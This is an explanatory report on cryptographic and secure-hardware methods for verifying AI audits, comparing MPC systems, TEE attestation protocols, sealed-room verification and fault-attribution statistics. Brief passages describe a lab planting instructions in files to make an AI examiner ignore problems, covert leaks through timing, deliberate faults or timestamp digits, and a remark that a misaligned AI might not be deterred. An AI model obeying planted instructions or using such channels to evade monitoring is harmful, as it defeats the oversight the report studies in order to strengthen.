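- One run produces only the next token. If each token required a full run, 299 answers of 200 tokens would take about a week.
- Distance adds delay. Ma and colleagues measured 1.1 seconds for BERT, but estimate 3.4 seconds over a fast local network and 9.9 seconds over a slower one.
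- They treat the model's weights as public unless they state otherwise, whereas an audit usually has to hide them.

The assumption that everyone follows the rules is a bigger obstacle than speed, because audits exist to catch labs that don't. Research from 2025 showed that if a protocol makes this assumption, a participant who breaks its rules during training can corrupt the model or reconstruct others' data with almost no risk of detection.

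*Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) protects against any kind of cheating by one of three servers. Running GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 64 tokens took 39 seconds, plus 274 seconds of preparation. Without the protection, it took 10 seconds, plus 160 seconds of preparation. In an audit with a lab and two auditors, this protection would fail if the lab colluded with one of the auditors.

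LightShark, by Zeng, Feng and colleagues (2026), comes closer to what an audit needs because it has two participants, either of whom may cheat, as in an audit with one lab and one auditor. It runs BERT and GPT models 1.49 to 2.69 times as fast as Shark, the leading system of this kind from 2025, and reduces the data sent for BERT by two thirds.

| System | Task | Time | Assumption about the participants |
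|---|---|---|---|
| FuseFSS (Ma and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), 64 tokens | 10.6 seconds, plus 6.6 to prepare keys | Two servers follow the rules and do not conspire, and the dealer is honest |
| PUMA, as reported by Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services* | A 7-billion-parameter model, one token | About 5 minutes | Three servers follow the rules, and no two conspire |
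| Mosformer (Cheng and colleagues) | GPT-2, 64 tokens | 39 seconds, plus 274 to prepare | At most one of three servers cheats |
| LightShark (Zeng and colleagues) | BERT and GPT models | 1.49 to 2.69 times as fast as Shark | At most one of two participants cheats |

These figures do not give a reliable ranking. Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026) warn in *Beyond Latency* that researchers usually test such systems under narrow and differing conditions, and often report only one measure of speed. Zhou and colleagues found that most tests of cryptographic protection use models no larger than about the size of BERT.

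Accuracy can also fall. In one of Mosformer's faster settings, rounding lowered BERT's accuracy on a question-answering task from 90.6% to 89.1%. That 1.5-point drop is larger than the 1% failure rate the regulator in the running example allows, so auditors would have to measure the effect of rounding before relying on the verdict.

### When the software differs from the proof

A security proof covers only the exact protocol it analyses, and programmers often use a faster version. In *When Trying to Catch Cheaters Breaks the MPC*, Brüggemann and Schneider (2026) found such flaws in several published systems that assume most participants are honest. The proofs assumed that participants check each message immediately, but the optimised versions left the checks until the end. Before those checks, a cheater could send false data to an honest participant and learn secrets from the resulting mismatches.

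Later researchers built on the same idea without noticing the problem, which spread to MP-SPDZ, the most popular software for MPC. The maintainers of the affected programs fixed the problem before Brüggemann and Schneider published the attack. Delaying checks can be safe if the protocol's proof accounts for the delay, as SPDZ's does. A regulator should therefore ask for a proof of the optimised protocol and an independent review that compares it with the code the participants will run.

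### Which audits are within reach

Pooled statistics are the easiest case. Suppose three auditors found 3, 5 and 4 failures and want to publish only the total. Each auditor splits its count into three shares and distributes them, then each auditor adds up the shares it holds. This takes no triples and almost no time, even with thousands of counts. Comparing the total with a limit takes some extra work, but they only do it once.

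However, secrecy makes invented counts harder to spot. The defence that compares each auditor's reports with its earlier ones only works if those reports are visible. If the counts are secret, the auditors would have to run the comparison inside the protocol as well, which should be practical for a few numbers per auditor.

Small models, including filters, credit-scoring models and simple medical classifiers, are also practical. Moderate-sized image classifiers are feasible if the auditor can wait. *CryptDough* (2026) reports that its general engine for secure computation ran a version of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, on 192 images up to 4.7 times as fast as MP-SPDZ in the strictest security setting. The lab has to cooperate in any of these audits, since Zhou and colleagues found no cryptographic protection against a model's provider that customers could adopt on their own.

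A full audit of a frontier chatbot is not yet feasible if the weights and prompts must both stay secret and most participants may cheat. The model is much larger than those in the table, and it has to write thousands of long answers that someone must then score. The auditor can instead show the lab the prompts after the lab has committed to the weights, and demand a proof for as much of the test as the lab can feasibly prove. If the prompts have to stay secret, the lab and the auditor need something else they both trust, such as a chip.

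## Can secure hardware stand in for a trusted auditor?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) comes close to the trusted auditor of the ideal world. It processes the model and prompts directly, without secret sharing or cryptographic proofs, so it can run at nearly normal speed.

### How attestation works

The owner of an ordinary server can read everything in its memory. Many trusted execution environments (TEEs) prevent this by encrypting data before it leaves the processor, with a key that no software on the machine can read (Gloria Z, 2026, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*). The processor also hashes each piece of software it loads at startup. The resulting record, called a measurement, changes if anyone changes the software.

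An audit can use these features as follows:

1. The host (whoever operates the machine) starts the agreed audit program in the TEE. The program creates a fresh pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one inside.
2. The chip signs an attestation that contains the measurement and the public key.
3. The lab and the auditors use the manufacturer's certificate to check that the signature comes from a genuine chip. They also check that the measurement matches the program they reviewed, and that the attestation contains a random number they have just chosen, so the host cannot reuse an old one.
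4. They encrypt the model and the prompts for the TEE and send them.

The host passes on the encrypted data but cannot read it. It also cannot substitute its own public key, because the chip signed the real one.

The participants no longer have to trust each other, but they have to trust several other things:

| What they trust | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer's keys | Anyone who controls them could sign an attestation for an audit that never took place |
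| The chip's design and firmware (its built-in software) | A flaw could let the host read the data or change the result |
| Physical security | Someone with access to the machine could extract its secrets |
| The measurement | It could leave out a setting that affects the result |
| The audit program | It could contain an error or a deliberate leak |

Gloria Z finds trust in the hardware's keys the hardest assumption to accept, because a few companies generate them and outsiders cannot see how. An incomplete measurement of the software may be the most likely failure, since a cheater can exploit it without breaking any cryptography. The security firm Trail of Bits stressed this problem when it reviewed WhatsApp's TEE-based AI service. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) adds that the most basic attestations cover only the hardware and firmware at launch,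 and that cloud customers often get little evidence about the software running on top. A regulator should therefore insist on an attestation that includes the scoring code and its settings. It also needs someone to compile the published source code and confirm that the result's hash matches the attested one.

### The Attestable Audits protocol

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol that covers everything from preparing the model to answering customers.

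1. **Preparing the model.** The lab may need a smaller copy of its model to fit in the TEE. It sends the encrypted model to a TEE, which makes the copy by storing the weights with fewer digits. The TEE then issues an attestation that links the hash of the original to the hash of the copy.
2. **Running the audit.** The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and data beforehand. A fresh TEE receives these from the auditor and the model from the lab. It runs the tests in a sandbox, a closed-off area that stops malicious code in the model or the tests from tampering with the rest of the program, and outputs one overall score.
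3. **Publishing the result.** The TEE issues an attestation that binds the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the data. This goes into a public log, which works like a public bulletin board.
4. **Answering customers.** The lab also runs its product in a TEE, which compares the model's hash with the published attestations and stops if they do not match. With each answer, the customer receives an attestation that links the model, its audit score, the question and the answer. A customer who gets a dangerous answer can show this to the regulator.

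The last step ties every answer to the audited model using far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. The lab also never sees the prompts.

In the prototype, Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B, with its weights cut to 4 bits, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. These TEEs run on ordinary processors (CPUs). They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation, and compared the enclave with three other setups.

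| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Correct answers on general knowledge | Toxic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 CPU cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 CPU cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 CPU cores (same hourly price as the enclave) | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| GPU, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

By these figures, the enclave costs about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The paper reports a factor of 21.7, but that matches the ratio for four CPU cores without an enclave ($2.61 against $0.12). The enclave itself raises the cost by a factor of only 2.2, and the rest of the difference comes from running a language model on a CPU instead of a GPU.

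The 48-fold overhead is still affordable because the baseline is small. At the prototype's speed, 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each would take about 30 hours and cost about $12. The enclave would need about nine hours for 299 such answers, while FuseFSS, the fast MPC system, would need about a week with a model of the same size.

The smaller copy is a more serious problem than the cost. It did noticeably worse on general knowledge than the GPU version, partly because it could take in less text at once. The two versions' rates of toxic answers, 2.4% and 2.6%, differ by one prompt out of 500, and 500 prompts are too few to tell whether the rounding affected safety. The attestation from the first step proves that the copy came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. The regulator should therefore require the lab either to sell the audited copy or to use hardware that can run the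 original.

### What GPUs with TEEs allow in 2026

NVIDIA's H100, a GPU widely used for AI, has its own TEE mode. The GPU produces an attestation about its firmware, the program in the CPU's TEE checks it, and the two chips then communicate over an encrypted connection. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes an arrangement in which a separate authority checks the evidence and then releases the key to the model's weights, which become readable only inside the measured program and the protected GPU session.

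Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, tested this with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. They used the small model GPT-2 and five rows from a set of biology questions as stand-ins for the secret data. The two organisations took 28 minutes to agree on the evaluation and run it, including 71 seconds to transfer the data and compute the result. People spent the rest of the time reviewing and approving the code, and some wished for something as simple as a web browser's lock icon. Trask and colleagues cite a performance loss of under 5% from the GPU's protection. Schnabl and colleagues expect a complete audit system on such GPUs to have an overhead of about five times, still far below their prototype's.

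A frontier model does not fit on one GPU, so the protected area has to extend across many. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues noted that the H100's TEE mode did not support this. Newer hardware is now available, and Phala, a company that rents out TEEs, also accepts attestations from NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Apple and Google describe TEE-based AI services that include GPUs or Google's own AI chips. But Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal details of the model, and Gloria Z notes that researchers have demonstrated verification protocols with small models in CPU enclaves but still have to test them on frontier models. A regulator can reasonably demand a TEE audit of a model that fits on one GPU, but should start with a pilot for the largest models.

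### Linking several attested steps

An audit may involve more parties and steps than *Attestable Audits* provides for. One company might supply the model, a second the tests and a third the program that scores the answers. Designers have so far built a new protocol for each arrangement. *Cove*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, instead offers reusable building blocks that parties who don't trust each other can combine into an audit with several attested steps. Its examples include a confidential benchmark and a service whose answers come with proof of the model's capabilities. The code is public, and the confidential benchmark has run from start to finish on Intel's TEEs.

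If each attestation contains the hashes of a step's inputs and outputs, the regulator can check that the model leaving one step is the one entering the next. But if someone breaks the TEE in any step, all the later steps may run correctly on false data.

The parties also need protection from each other inside the TEE. A standard TEE hides the data from the host but treats everything inside as trustworthy, so an auditor's scoring code could copy the lab's weights into its report. Thijsman and colleagues run each party's code in a separate sandbox. A manifest lists the participants, the permitted connections between their programs and the results that may leave the TEE. The manifest is part of the attestation, and nobody can change it while the machine is running. In their tests, some programs took almost no extra time and others took up to about twice as long, depending on how they used memory.

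### An AI model as the examiner

Some audit questions, such as whether a lab's code applies the safety filter that its documentation describes, have no scoring formula. *Agentic Witnessing* puts an AI model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) to examine the lab's files. The regulator asks questions, and the model searches and reads the files but may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

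Each reply is one of four possible answers, so it reveals at most two bits. A session of 40 questions therefore reveals at most 80 bits, which is too few to extract a 256-bit secret key, let alone a model's weights. This bound applies to each session, so the lab also has to limit the number of sessions.

The prototype examined the code for 21 computer science papers. The experimenters asked it whether the code implemented the paper and whether there was good evidence that the code had produced the paper's results. It mostly answered yes, and its five unexpected answers seemed correct on inspection. When they substituted a randomly chosen wrong paper, it answered no every time. It was less consistent on three questions that were more subjective, such as whether the code was production quality. Substituting the wrong paper changed 18 of its 63 answers to these questions, even though the code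 was the same. A regulator should therefore ask about specific facts and repeat important questions.

The test did not show that the system keeps information secret. The computer had no suitable trusted execution environment (TEE), so the prototype only simulated one. The prototype also sent the files to an outside company's model, because small models that fit in a TEE reasoned less well.

A lab can also hide instructions in its files that tell the examiner to ignore problems. The design cannot prevent this, but the lab has to plant the instructions before the audit, and the signed record shows which files the examiner read. However, only the lab can decrypt the detailed record, so it will deter the lab only if a regulator can force the lab to disclose it.

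### Why the result may never arrive

The host of a TEE can cut the power or block its messages, and the chip cannot prevent either. Even a TEE that works perfectly therefore does not provide guaranteed output delivery. Schnabl and colleagues assume an attacker who can intercept, alter and forge messages, but exclude attacks that only stop the service.

If the lab hosts the TEE, the TEE can encrypt the verdict so that only the regulator can read it, and make pass and fail messages the same length so that the lab cannot pick out and block the bad results. A neutral cloud company could host the TEE instead, which would prevent the lab from shutting it down itself, though the company still could.

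A newly started trusted execution environment (TEE) has no record of earlier attempts, but in *Attestable Audits* it publishes an attestation to a public log when it starts. If the log contains a start without a result, the regulator can count that as a failed attempt.

### Flaws in the hardware and the use of several vendors

Researchers have repeatedly broken the security of TEEs. Some attacks require physical access to the machine, while others use software running on it to infer secrets from timing or other side effects of a computation. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with an update, and the attestation shows which firmware version was running, so the regulator can reject outdated machines. But an update cannot repair an audit that someone has already manipulated or recover stolen weights.

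Trusted execution environments (TEEs) were designed to protect customers from software attacks by a cloud operator. In an audit, the lab may own the machine and have months to experiment on it, so the regulator should have the audit run in a guarded building that the lab does not control. Even this may not be enough against a government. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways to oversee AI models in use and judged none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

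To depend less on a single manufacturer, the participants can run the same audit on TEEs from several. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes the result more trustworthy but the data less safe. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking each of three vendors' devices, independently of the others, and the regulator accepts a verdict only if all three devices agree. The attacker then has a 0.0125% chance of breaking all three devices, which is necessary to forge a verdict, but about a 14% chance of breaking at least one, which is enough to expose the data.

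| | One device | Three devices |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the attacker can forge a verdict | 5% | 0.05³ ≈ 0.01% |
| Chance that the attacker can steal the model or prompts | 5% | 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14% |

A single broken device can also block the verdict by disagreeing with the others, and even honest devices may disagree if they round numbers differently. The 0.01% figure is too optimistic if the vendors share components or software.

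The lab may refuse to nearly triple its risk of theft to get a more reliable verdict. One alternative is to split the model and the prompts into shares and give each device only one share. An attacker would then have to break all three devices to steal anything, but the audit would be as slow as any other secure multiparty computation. Another alternative is to use one vendor at a time and switch if someone finds a flaw. *Dstack* (2025) describes software that makes it easier to move a program between vendors' TEEs.

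### Devices that only one side trusts

Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, argues against looking for a chip that everyone can trust. The paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, deals with a treaty between rival states. A government and all its companies may conspire to cheat, so a chip maker in either country would be suspect.

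Inspecting the chip would not prove that it can be trusted, according to Cankaya. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only how its silicon was treated, without adding or moving any circuits. Such a change is almost impossible to see, even with an electron microscope. Arms control experts spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

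Cankaya's design gives each side its own devices and compares their results. With a lab and a regulator as the two sides, it would work like this:

1. Devices on the network cables copy and hash everything that enters or leaves the lab's AI servers. Only the hashes leave the building, and the lab keeps the data. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe this part in more detail.
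2. The regulator later picks some of the hashes, and the lab enters the matching data into a sealed room on its own site.
3. In the room, a computer from each side checks the data against the hashes, reruns the AI computation and decides whether it followed the rules.
4. If the computers agree, a short verdict leaves the room. If they disagree, nothing leaves, and both sides investigate.

The regulator's computer has access to the lab's secrets, so the lab has to control what that computer can send out. An optical splitter, which is little more than fused glass fibres, gives the lab a copy of every outgoing message. The lab's own equipment then retransmits the message, which removes any signal hidden in its timing or in the light itself. A second splitter lets the regulator check that the lab has not altered the message. Both sides can inspect the splitters under a microscope, which they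 could not usefully do with a processor.

A computer simple enough to be secure is too slow to run a large model, so it sends the inputs to an ordinary GPU and compares the GPU's output with the output the lab claims to have produced. It does not share the lab's claimed output with the GPU, so a compromised GPU cannot just copy it.

This largely avoids the trade-off of using several vendors. A malicious device can see secrets but has almost no way to send them out, and it cannot get a false verdict approved on its own. It can still leak one bit each time it deliberately causes a disagreement, so the two sides must agree on how many faults to tolerate. Either side can also block the verdict. The design relies on guards, sensors and inspections to keep the room sealed and the cables in place. If zero-knowledge proofs become fast enough, Cankaya would use them instead of the room.

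One online reader pointed out that the system cannot detect a data centre that the other side does not know about, so the two sides would still need a reliable way to track chips. Cankaya agreed, but considers this mainly a political problem and outside the paper's scope. Another reader doubted that labs could make every computation exactly repeatable without losing much speed. Cankaya replied that the main programs for running language models already give identical results under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this for running models but not for training them. A third noted that the design only addresses cheating by humans, whereas a misaligned AI model might not be deterred by the risk of being caught.

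Others think a chip acceptable to both sides is worth pursuing. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes adding open-source, tamper-resistant mechanisms to AI chips that every party could inspect. Gloria Z thinks most flaws in TEEs can be fixed and points to open chip designs that companies already use in products, though there is no settled way to give a chip its secret key. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sets the standard as hardware that reveals tampering, as in nuclear inspections, because no hardware can make tampering impossible. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) combines elements of both approaches, with simple monitoring devices in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have verified.

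Most audits take place within one country, where the lab is unlikely to control the chip maker. For these audits, a TEE in a guarded building is a reasonable choice and much simpler than Cankaya's sealed room. But the regulator should check the chip maker's independence as carefully as the auditor's, because a chip maker that owns a large stake in the lab has a financial interest in the verdict its hardware signs.

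## When is a failed check evidence of cheating?

When the two computers in a sealed room disagree, both sides know that something went wrong, but not whether anyone cheated. Most failed checks leave a regulator with the same uncertainty. Given a mismatched hash, an odd set of answers or a missing result, it has to decide whether the lab lied, an auditor lied or a machine broke.

### Four kinds of evidence

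| Event | What it proves | About whom | Innocent causes that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid cheating certificate | Someone signed messages that break the protocol's rules | Whoever controlled the signing key | Stolen key, software error |
| Record that does not match its commitment | The data presented now are not the data committed to earlier | Whoever made the commitment and presented the data | Damaged file, wrong version, software error |
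| Statistical anomaly | The results would be unlikely if everyone had used the declared model and settings | Nobody in particular | Numerical differences, bad luck, hardware faults, software errors |
| Missing message or abort | A message did not arrive in time | The sender, or anyone able to block the message | Network failure, server crash |

A certificate is the best evidence of the four, but it does not prove intent. The definition of public verifiability rules out certificates against honest participants, meaning those who followed the protocol exactly. If a programming error makes a lab's software build a wrong circuit, the lab has not followed the protocol, and the certificate against it is valid. Someone who steals a lab's signing key can also incriminate the lab. The regulator can require labs to report stolen keys at once, and give little weight to a theft that a lab reports only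 after a certificate appears.

A mismatch with a commitment shows that something changed, but not how much. One flipped bit in a file of model weights produces a completely different hash, just as a different model would. An honest lab can still clear itself by finding an intact backup, because nobody can feasibly construct other data that match the commitment. Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the June 2026 paper that proposed the sealed room, treats missing or mismatched data as an outright failure by the lab. That is reasonable if the lab has promised to keep the data, but the lab may have kept poor records rather than cheated.

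If the data match but a rerun gives a different output, the lab may have run a different computation or misdescribed its settings, or the equipment may be faulty. If the regulator's and the lab's computers give different outputs, the regulator cannot conclude anything about the lab, because its own computer may be faulty.

When a message is missing, it helps to know whether the sender sent it. Cankaya suggests that monitoring devices could sign a running summary of everything they have sent. If one message disappears and a later one gets through, the summary shows that the device sent the missing message, so the regulator can look for the fault, or the culprit, along the message's route.

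### How much honest runs differ

Numerical differences are the most common innocent cause of a failed check when an auditor reruns a language model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model produced 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, although it was set to choose the most likely token every time. The order in which a chip adds numbers affects rounding, and that order depends partly on how many other requests the chip is handling. In models that activate only some of their weights for each token, other users' requests can also affect which weights the model uses.

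Their own test copes with this by measuring how far apart two runs are:

1. The lab and the auditor agree on a seed for the random numbers that the model uses to choose its words. With the same seed, more than 98% of tokens came out identical in their experiments.
2. For each token, the auditor calculates a score for every candidate, consisting of the model's own rating plus the random number. The candidate with the highest score should be the lab's token.
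3. If it isn't, the auditor records the difference. A gap of 0.01 between the two candidates suggests rounding, while a gap of 3 is hard to explain that way.
4. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold, which it has set using runs on trusted machines.

The test could reliably detect a model with its weights cut to 4 bits from 300 tokens of output. But the threshold depends on which honest runs the auditor counts as normal. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled runs from two types of GPU, the normal range for one model became so wide that they had trouble detecting a small increase in the randomness of its word choice. The test worked well again when the GPUs matched. The checks are therefore weaker if a regulator lets labs use any hardware.

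A failed check can also reveal a real fault when no one has cheated. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that kept its models from choosing the most likely tokens, so that some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. The bug went unnoticed for weeks. A test that flagged those answers would have correctly detected that the service was not running as specified, but a regulator would have been wrong to infer fraud.

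### How many alarms are real

Suppose that 1% of audits involve cheating, and that a check flags 90% of those audits and 1% of honest ones. Out of 10,000 audits, the check flags 90 of the 100 that involve cheating and 99 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 90 of the 189 flagged audits, or about 48%, involve cheating.

In general, if π is the share of audits with cheating, d the detection rate and f the rate of false alarms,

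share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on π, the share of audits that involve cheating, which the regulator does not know. If π were 10%, 91% of alarms would be real, but if π were 0.1%, only about 8% would be real.

A second check can settle many of these cases if it is independent of the first, meaning that an honest audit that fails the first check is no more likely than other honest audits to fail the second. The table assumes that both checks have the same error rates and that the regulator acts only if an audit fails both.

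| Procedure | Cheating audits that fail (of 100) | Honest audits that fail (of 9,900) | Share of failures that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| Two independent checks | 81 | 1 | 99% |
| Two checks, with a shared fault behind a tenth of the false alarms | 81 | 11 | 88% |
| The same check twice, with the same faults | 90 | 99 | 48% |

If a bug caused the failure, repeating the check on the same machine with the same software adds nothing, because the bug will still be there. Even a fault that causes only one false alarm in ten makes a second failure much weaker evidence of cheating when both checks share it. Requiring both checks to fail also lets more cheats escape, 19 out of 100 instead of 10. An audit that fails one check and passes the other still has about an 8% chance of involving cheating, eight times the average, so the regulator should not simply close the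 case.

Making checks independent takes some effort. Cankaya describes an earlier design for catching sabotaged chips that relied on comparing physically different processors, but its prototype used 30 identical processors on a single chip, which can all make the same mistake. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests using different kinds of evidence, such as records of network traffic and power use, each with its own secure hardware. It also considers having three separate systems record the same commitments, one from each side and one from a third party, with an automatic alert if the records differ. If one system disagrees with the other two, investigators know where to look first, although the other two could share a fault or be colluding.

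### The attribution problem

Cankaya calls the difficulty of telling malice from malfunction the attribution problem. A failed hash check does not show whether someone tried to cheat, a cosmic ray flipped a bit, or software misjudged an unusual case. The checks deter cheaters less if they know they can pass off anomalies as malfunctions, but if the other side treats every bug as a deliberate violation, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya warns against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence, citing the overconfident assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

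Suppose checks catch 90% of cheats, but in half of those cases the regulator accepts the excuse of a technical fault and lets the result stand. A lab that cheats then faces consequences only 45% of the time. In the earlier example of a lab that gains 10 from a successful cheat and loses 10 if only the auditor finds out, deterrence required more than 50%. If the regulator instead accepts no excuses, an honest lab that goes through 50 audits, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, has about a 40% chance of being branded a cheat at least once. The problem would be worse under a treaty, which Cankaya expects to involve checking millions of computations a day. A 1% error rate would produce 10,000 false alarms per million checks.

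If inspectors tolerate a normal number of faults, a cheater may hide among them. *Verification for International AI Governance* gives the example of someone who smuggles data out of a data centre in the last digits of timestamps or decimal numbers, which inspectors would normally take for noise. A lab can also build a copy of the checking system and practise on it in secret until it knows which deviations pass.

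A fault budget, the number of failed checks a lab is allowed, limits how often the lab can pass off cheating as equipment failure. If honest equipment fails 1% of checks, the regulator expects 10 faults in 1,000 checks and could set the budget at 18, which an honest lab would exceed less than 1% of the time. A lab whose cheating adds five faults per 1,000 checks would exceed it only about 18% of the time. Over 10,000 checks, the same approach gives a budget of about 125, and the cheating lab, which would expect 150 faults, would exceed it about 98% of the time. Budgets should therefore cover long periods as well as short ones. The regulator should set them from its own tests, since a lab that supplies the figures has reason to exaggerate how unreliable its equipment is.

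The sealed room also needs a limit on faults because the regulator's computer can leak the lab's secrets by disagreeing on purpose. Over many checks, it can leak more than the one bit per fault that Cankaya mentions, because which checks fail also carries information. With at most 18 faults in 1,000 checks, the pattern could convey up to about 127 bits, or about half of a 256-bit key.

No fault budget can catch a lab that cheats once, when it matters most, and blames the failed check on a fault. The regulator must therefore be able to investigate a fault even when the lab is well within its budget.

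### Disclosure in stages

Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on a procedure that reveals more and more until it ends in a finding of either technical error or malice, but leaves the details open. For a lab and a regulator, it might look like this:

1. **Preserve the evidence.** The lab and the auditors immediately post hashes of their logs, software and disputed records on the public bulletin board. This reveals no secrets and stops anyone from rewriting the records later.
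2. **Repeat the check elsewhere.** Someone else runs it on different hardware with independently written software, which exposes most faults in the original checking equipment.
3. **Disclose the settings.** The lab states which chips, software versions and settings it used, and hands over its error logs. The auditor tries again under the same conditions.
4. **Open the disputed records.** The lab shows inspectors the data behind the failed check, and only those data, in a sealed room or a trusted execution environment.
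5. **Decide by a fixed date.** The investigators publish their finding and the reasons for it.

The early steps put little burden on the lab, so a 48% chance of cheating is enough to justify them. The regulator can reserve the fourth step for cases that have also failed an independent check.

A lab that blames a bug should have to reproduce it. If the old software gives exactly the recorded output when run on the old inputs, the result is consistent with the lab's explanation, but the lab could still have planted the bug deliberately. Investigators can check whether the bug also affected ordinary customers and whether it was in the software before the audit. A bug that appeared only during audits and only removed failures from the count would be hard to explain as an accident.

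Some investigations will not reach a clear answer. If the lab refuses a step or the evidence runs out, the regulator can leave the model uncertified without accusing anyone of fraud. If the regulator keeps the records, it can also reopen the case later. Cankaya points out that a cheater who fools today's software has to worry that better software might detect the cheating in the same records years later.

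### How long the evidence lasts

Old records are useful only if people can still trust the cryptography that protects them. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public. The findings do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, and both companies plan to move their own systems to it by mid-2027.

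Soghoian's (2026) *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* had described the day before how security experts were trying to guess the affected algorithms from indirect clues. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, urged organisations to move faster to the new standards. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reported that the agency also promised a faster timetable for retiring the old ones but gave no dates. Regulators therefore cannot assume that a signature will remain convincing for as long as they may need it as evidence, though none of this shows that anyone has broken an audit scheme.

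Suppose auditor A obtains a certificate against the lab in 2026, and in 2030 someone breaks the signature algorithm. Anyone could then forge the lab's signature, and the lab could claim that A had done so. To rely on the certificate, the regulator has to show that it existed before forgery was possible.

*Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007), an internet standard, describes how to prove that a record existed on a given date, for records that may have to last 30 years or more. The archive hashes every record, combines the hashes in groups, hashes each group, and repeats this until one hash is left. A timestamping authority signs that hash together with the date. If the archive combines hashes in pairs, it can prove that any one of 1,000 records existed on that date by producing about ten other hashes.

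The timestamp is itself a signature and can become weak too, so the archive has to renew it in time:

- If the signature algorithm is weakening, or someone has stolen the authority's key, the archive gets a new timestamp that covers the old one. It doesn't need the original records.
- If the hash function behind the records is weakening, the archive has to hash all the original records again with a new function and timestamp the result.

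The second kind of renewal is harder in an AI audit because only the lab has the model's weights. The regulator would have to require the lab to make a new commitment while the old one is still secure, along with a zero-knowledge proof that both contain the same model.

A dated copy alone will not save an unopened commitment. Take the commitments of the form gˣhʳ that make a failure count publicly auditable. If the lab found out which power of g equals h, say h = gᵏ, it could take an old commitment to 30 failures, made with the random number r, and open it as 8 by giving the random number as r + 22/k:

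g⁸ × h^(r + 22/k) = g⁸ × g²² × hʳ = g³⁰hʳ

The commitment would be genuine and its date correct, but the opening would be false. The regulator should therefore have important commitments opened or replaced before the old standard fails.

A regulator may not know when someone first became able to forge signatures. The weaknesses in the signature algorithm have always existed, as Anthropic and OpenAI note, and the companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. Someone else might have found the same weaknesses earlier and kept quiet. The first to report them were AI labs, which a regulator would audit. They informed the US government promptly, but a dishonest lab could use such a discovery to forge evidence while everyone else still trusted the algorithm. Requiring two signatures that rest on different mathematics would make this harder, and so would giving dated copies of the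 evidence to several institutions that the lab does not control.

Renewal also cannot restore secrecy. Anyone who copied encrypted prompts or weights during an audit can keep the copies and read them once the encryption fails, so participants should not post prompts or weights on a public board, even encrypted.

Secure hardware may be the hardest part to renew. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the US National Security Agency warned on December 2 that keys and signatures built into hardware may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. If a chip signs its attestations with an algorithm that is later broken, the regulator can preserve the old attestations with timestamps but would need new chips for the next audit.

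## What should a regulator do once cheating is established?

Suppose the lab in the running example gave auditor A a scrambled circuit that always outputs "pass". A holds a valid certificate of the cheat, and investigators have ruled out a stolen key and a software error. The regulator must limit the damage from the false result and make sure other labs have no reason to do the same.

### How large the loss must be

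Let G be what the lab gains if it cheats and escapes, F what it loses if the auditors catch it, and ε the probability that they do. On average, cheating earns the lab (1 − ε)G − εF, so it does not pay when

εF > (1 − ε)G

Suppose certifying an unsafe model is worth $500 million to the lab. Then F must exceed about $56 million (0.1/0.9 × $500 million) if ε is 0.9, $500 million if ε is 0.5, and $4.5 billion if ε is 0.1.

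Solving for ε instead gives ε > G/(G + F). If the lab's only loss is a fine of $1 million, ε must exceed 500/501, or about 99.8%. A protocol that opens all but one copy of a scrambled circuit would need more than 500 copies to reach that rate.

The formula assumes that a lab gains nothing if the auditors catch it, which is true only if they catch it before the release. If the lab sells the model for a year first, it has already collected G, and the condition becomes εF > G. At ε = 0.9, F then has to exceed about $556 million instead of $56 million. The difference is the $500 million the lab has already collected, so the regulator should take back the profits before it considers a fine.

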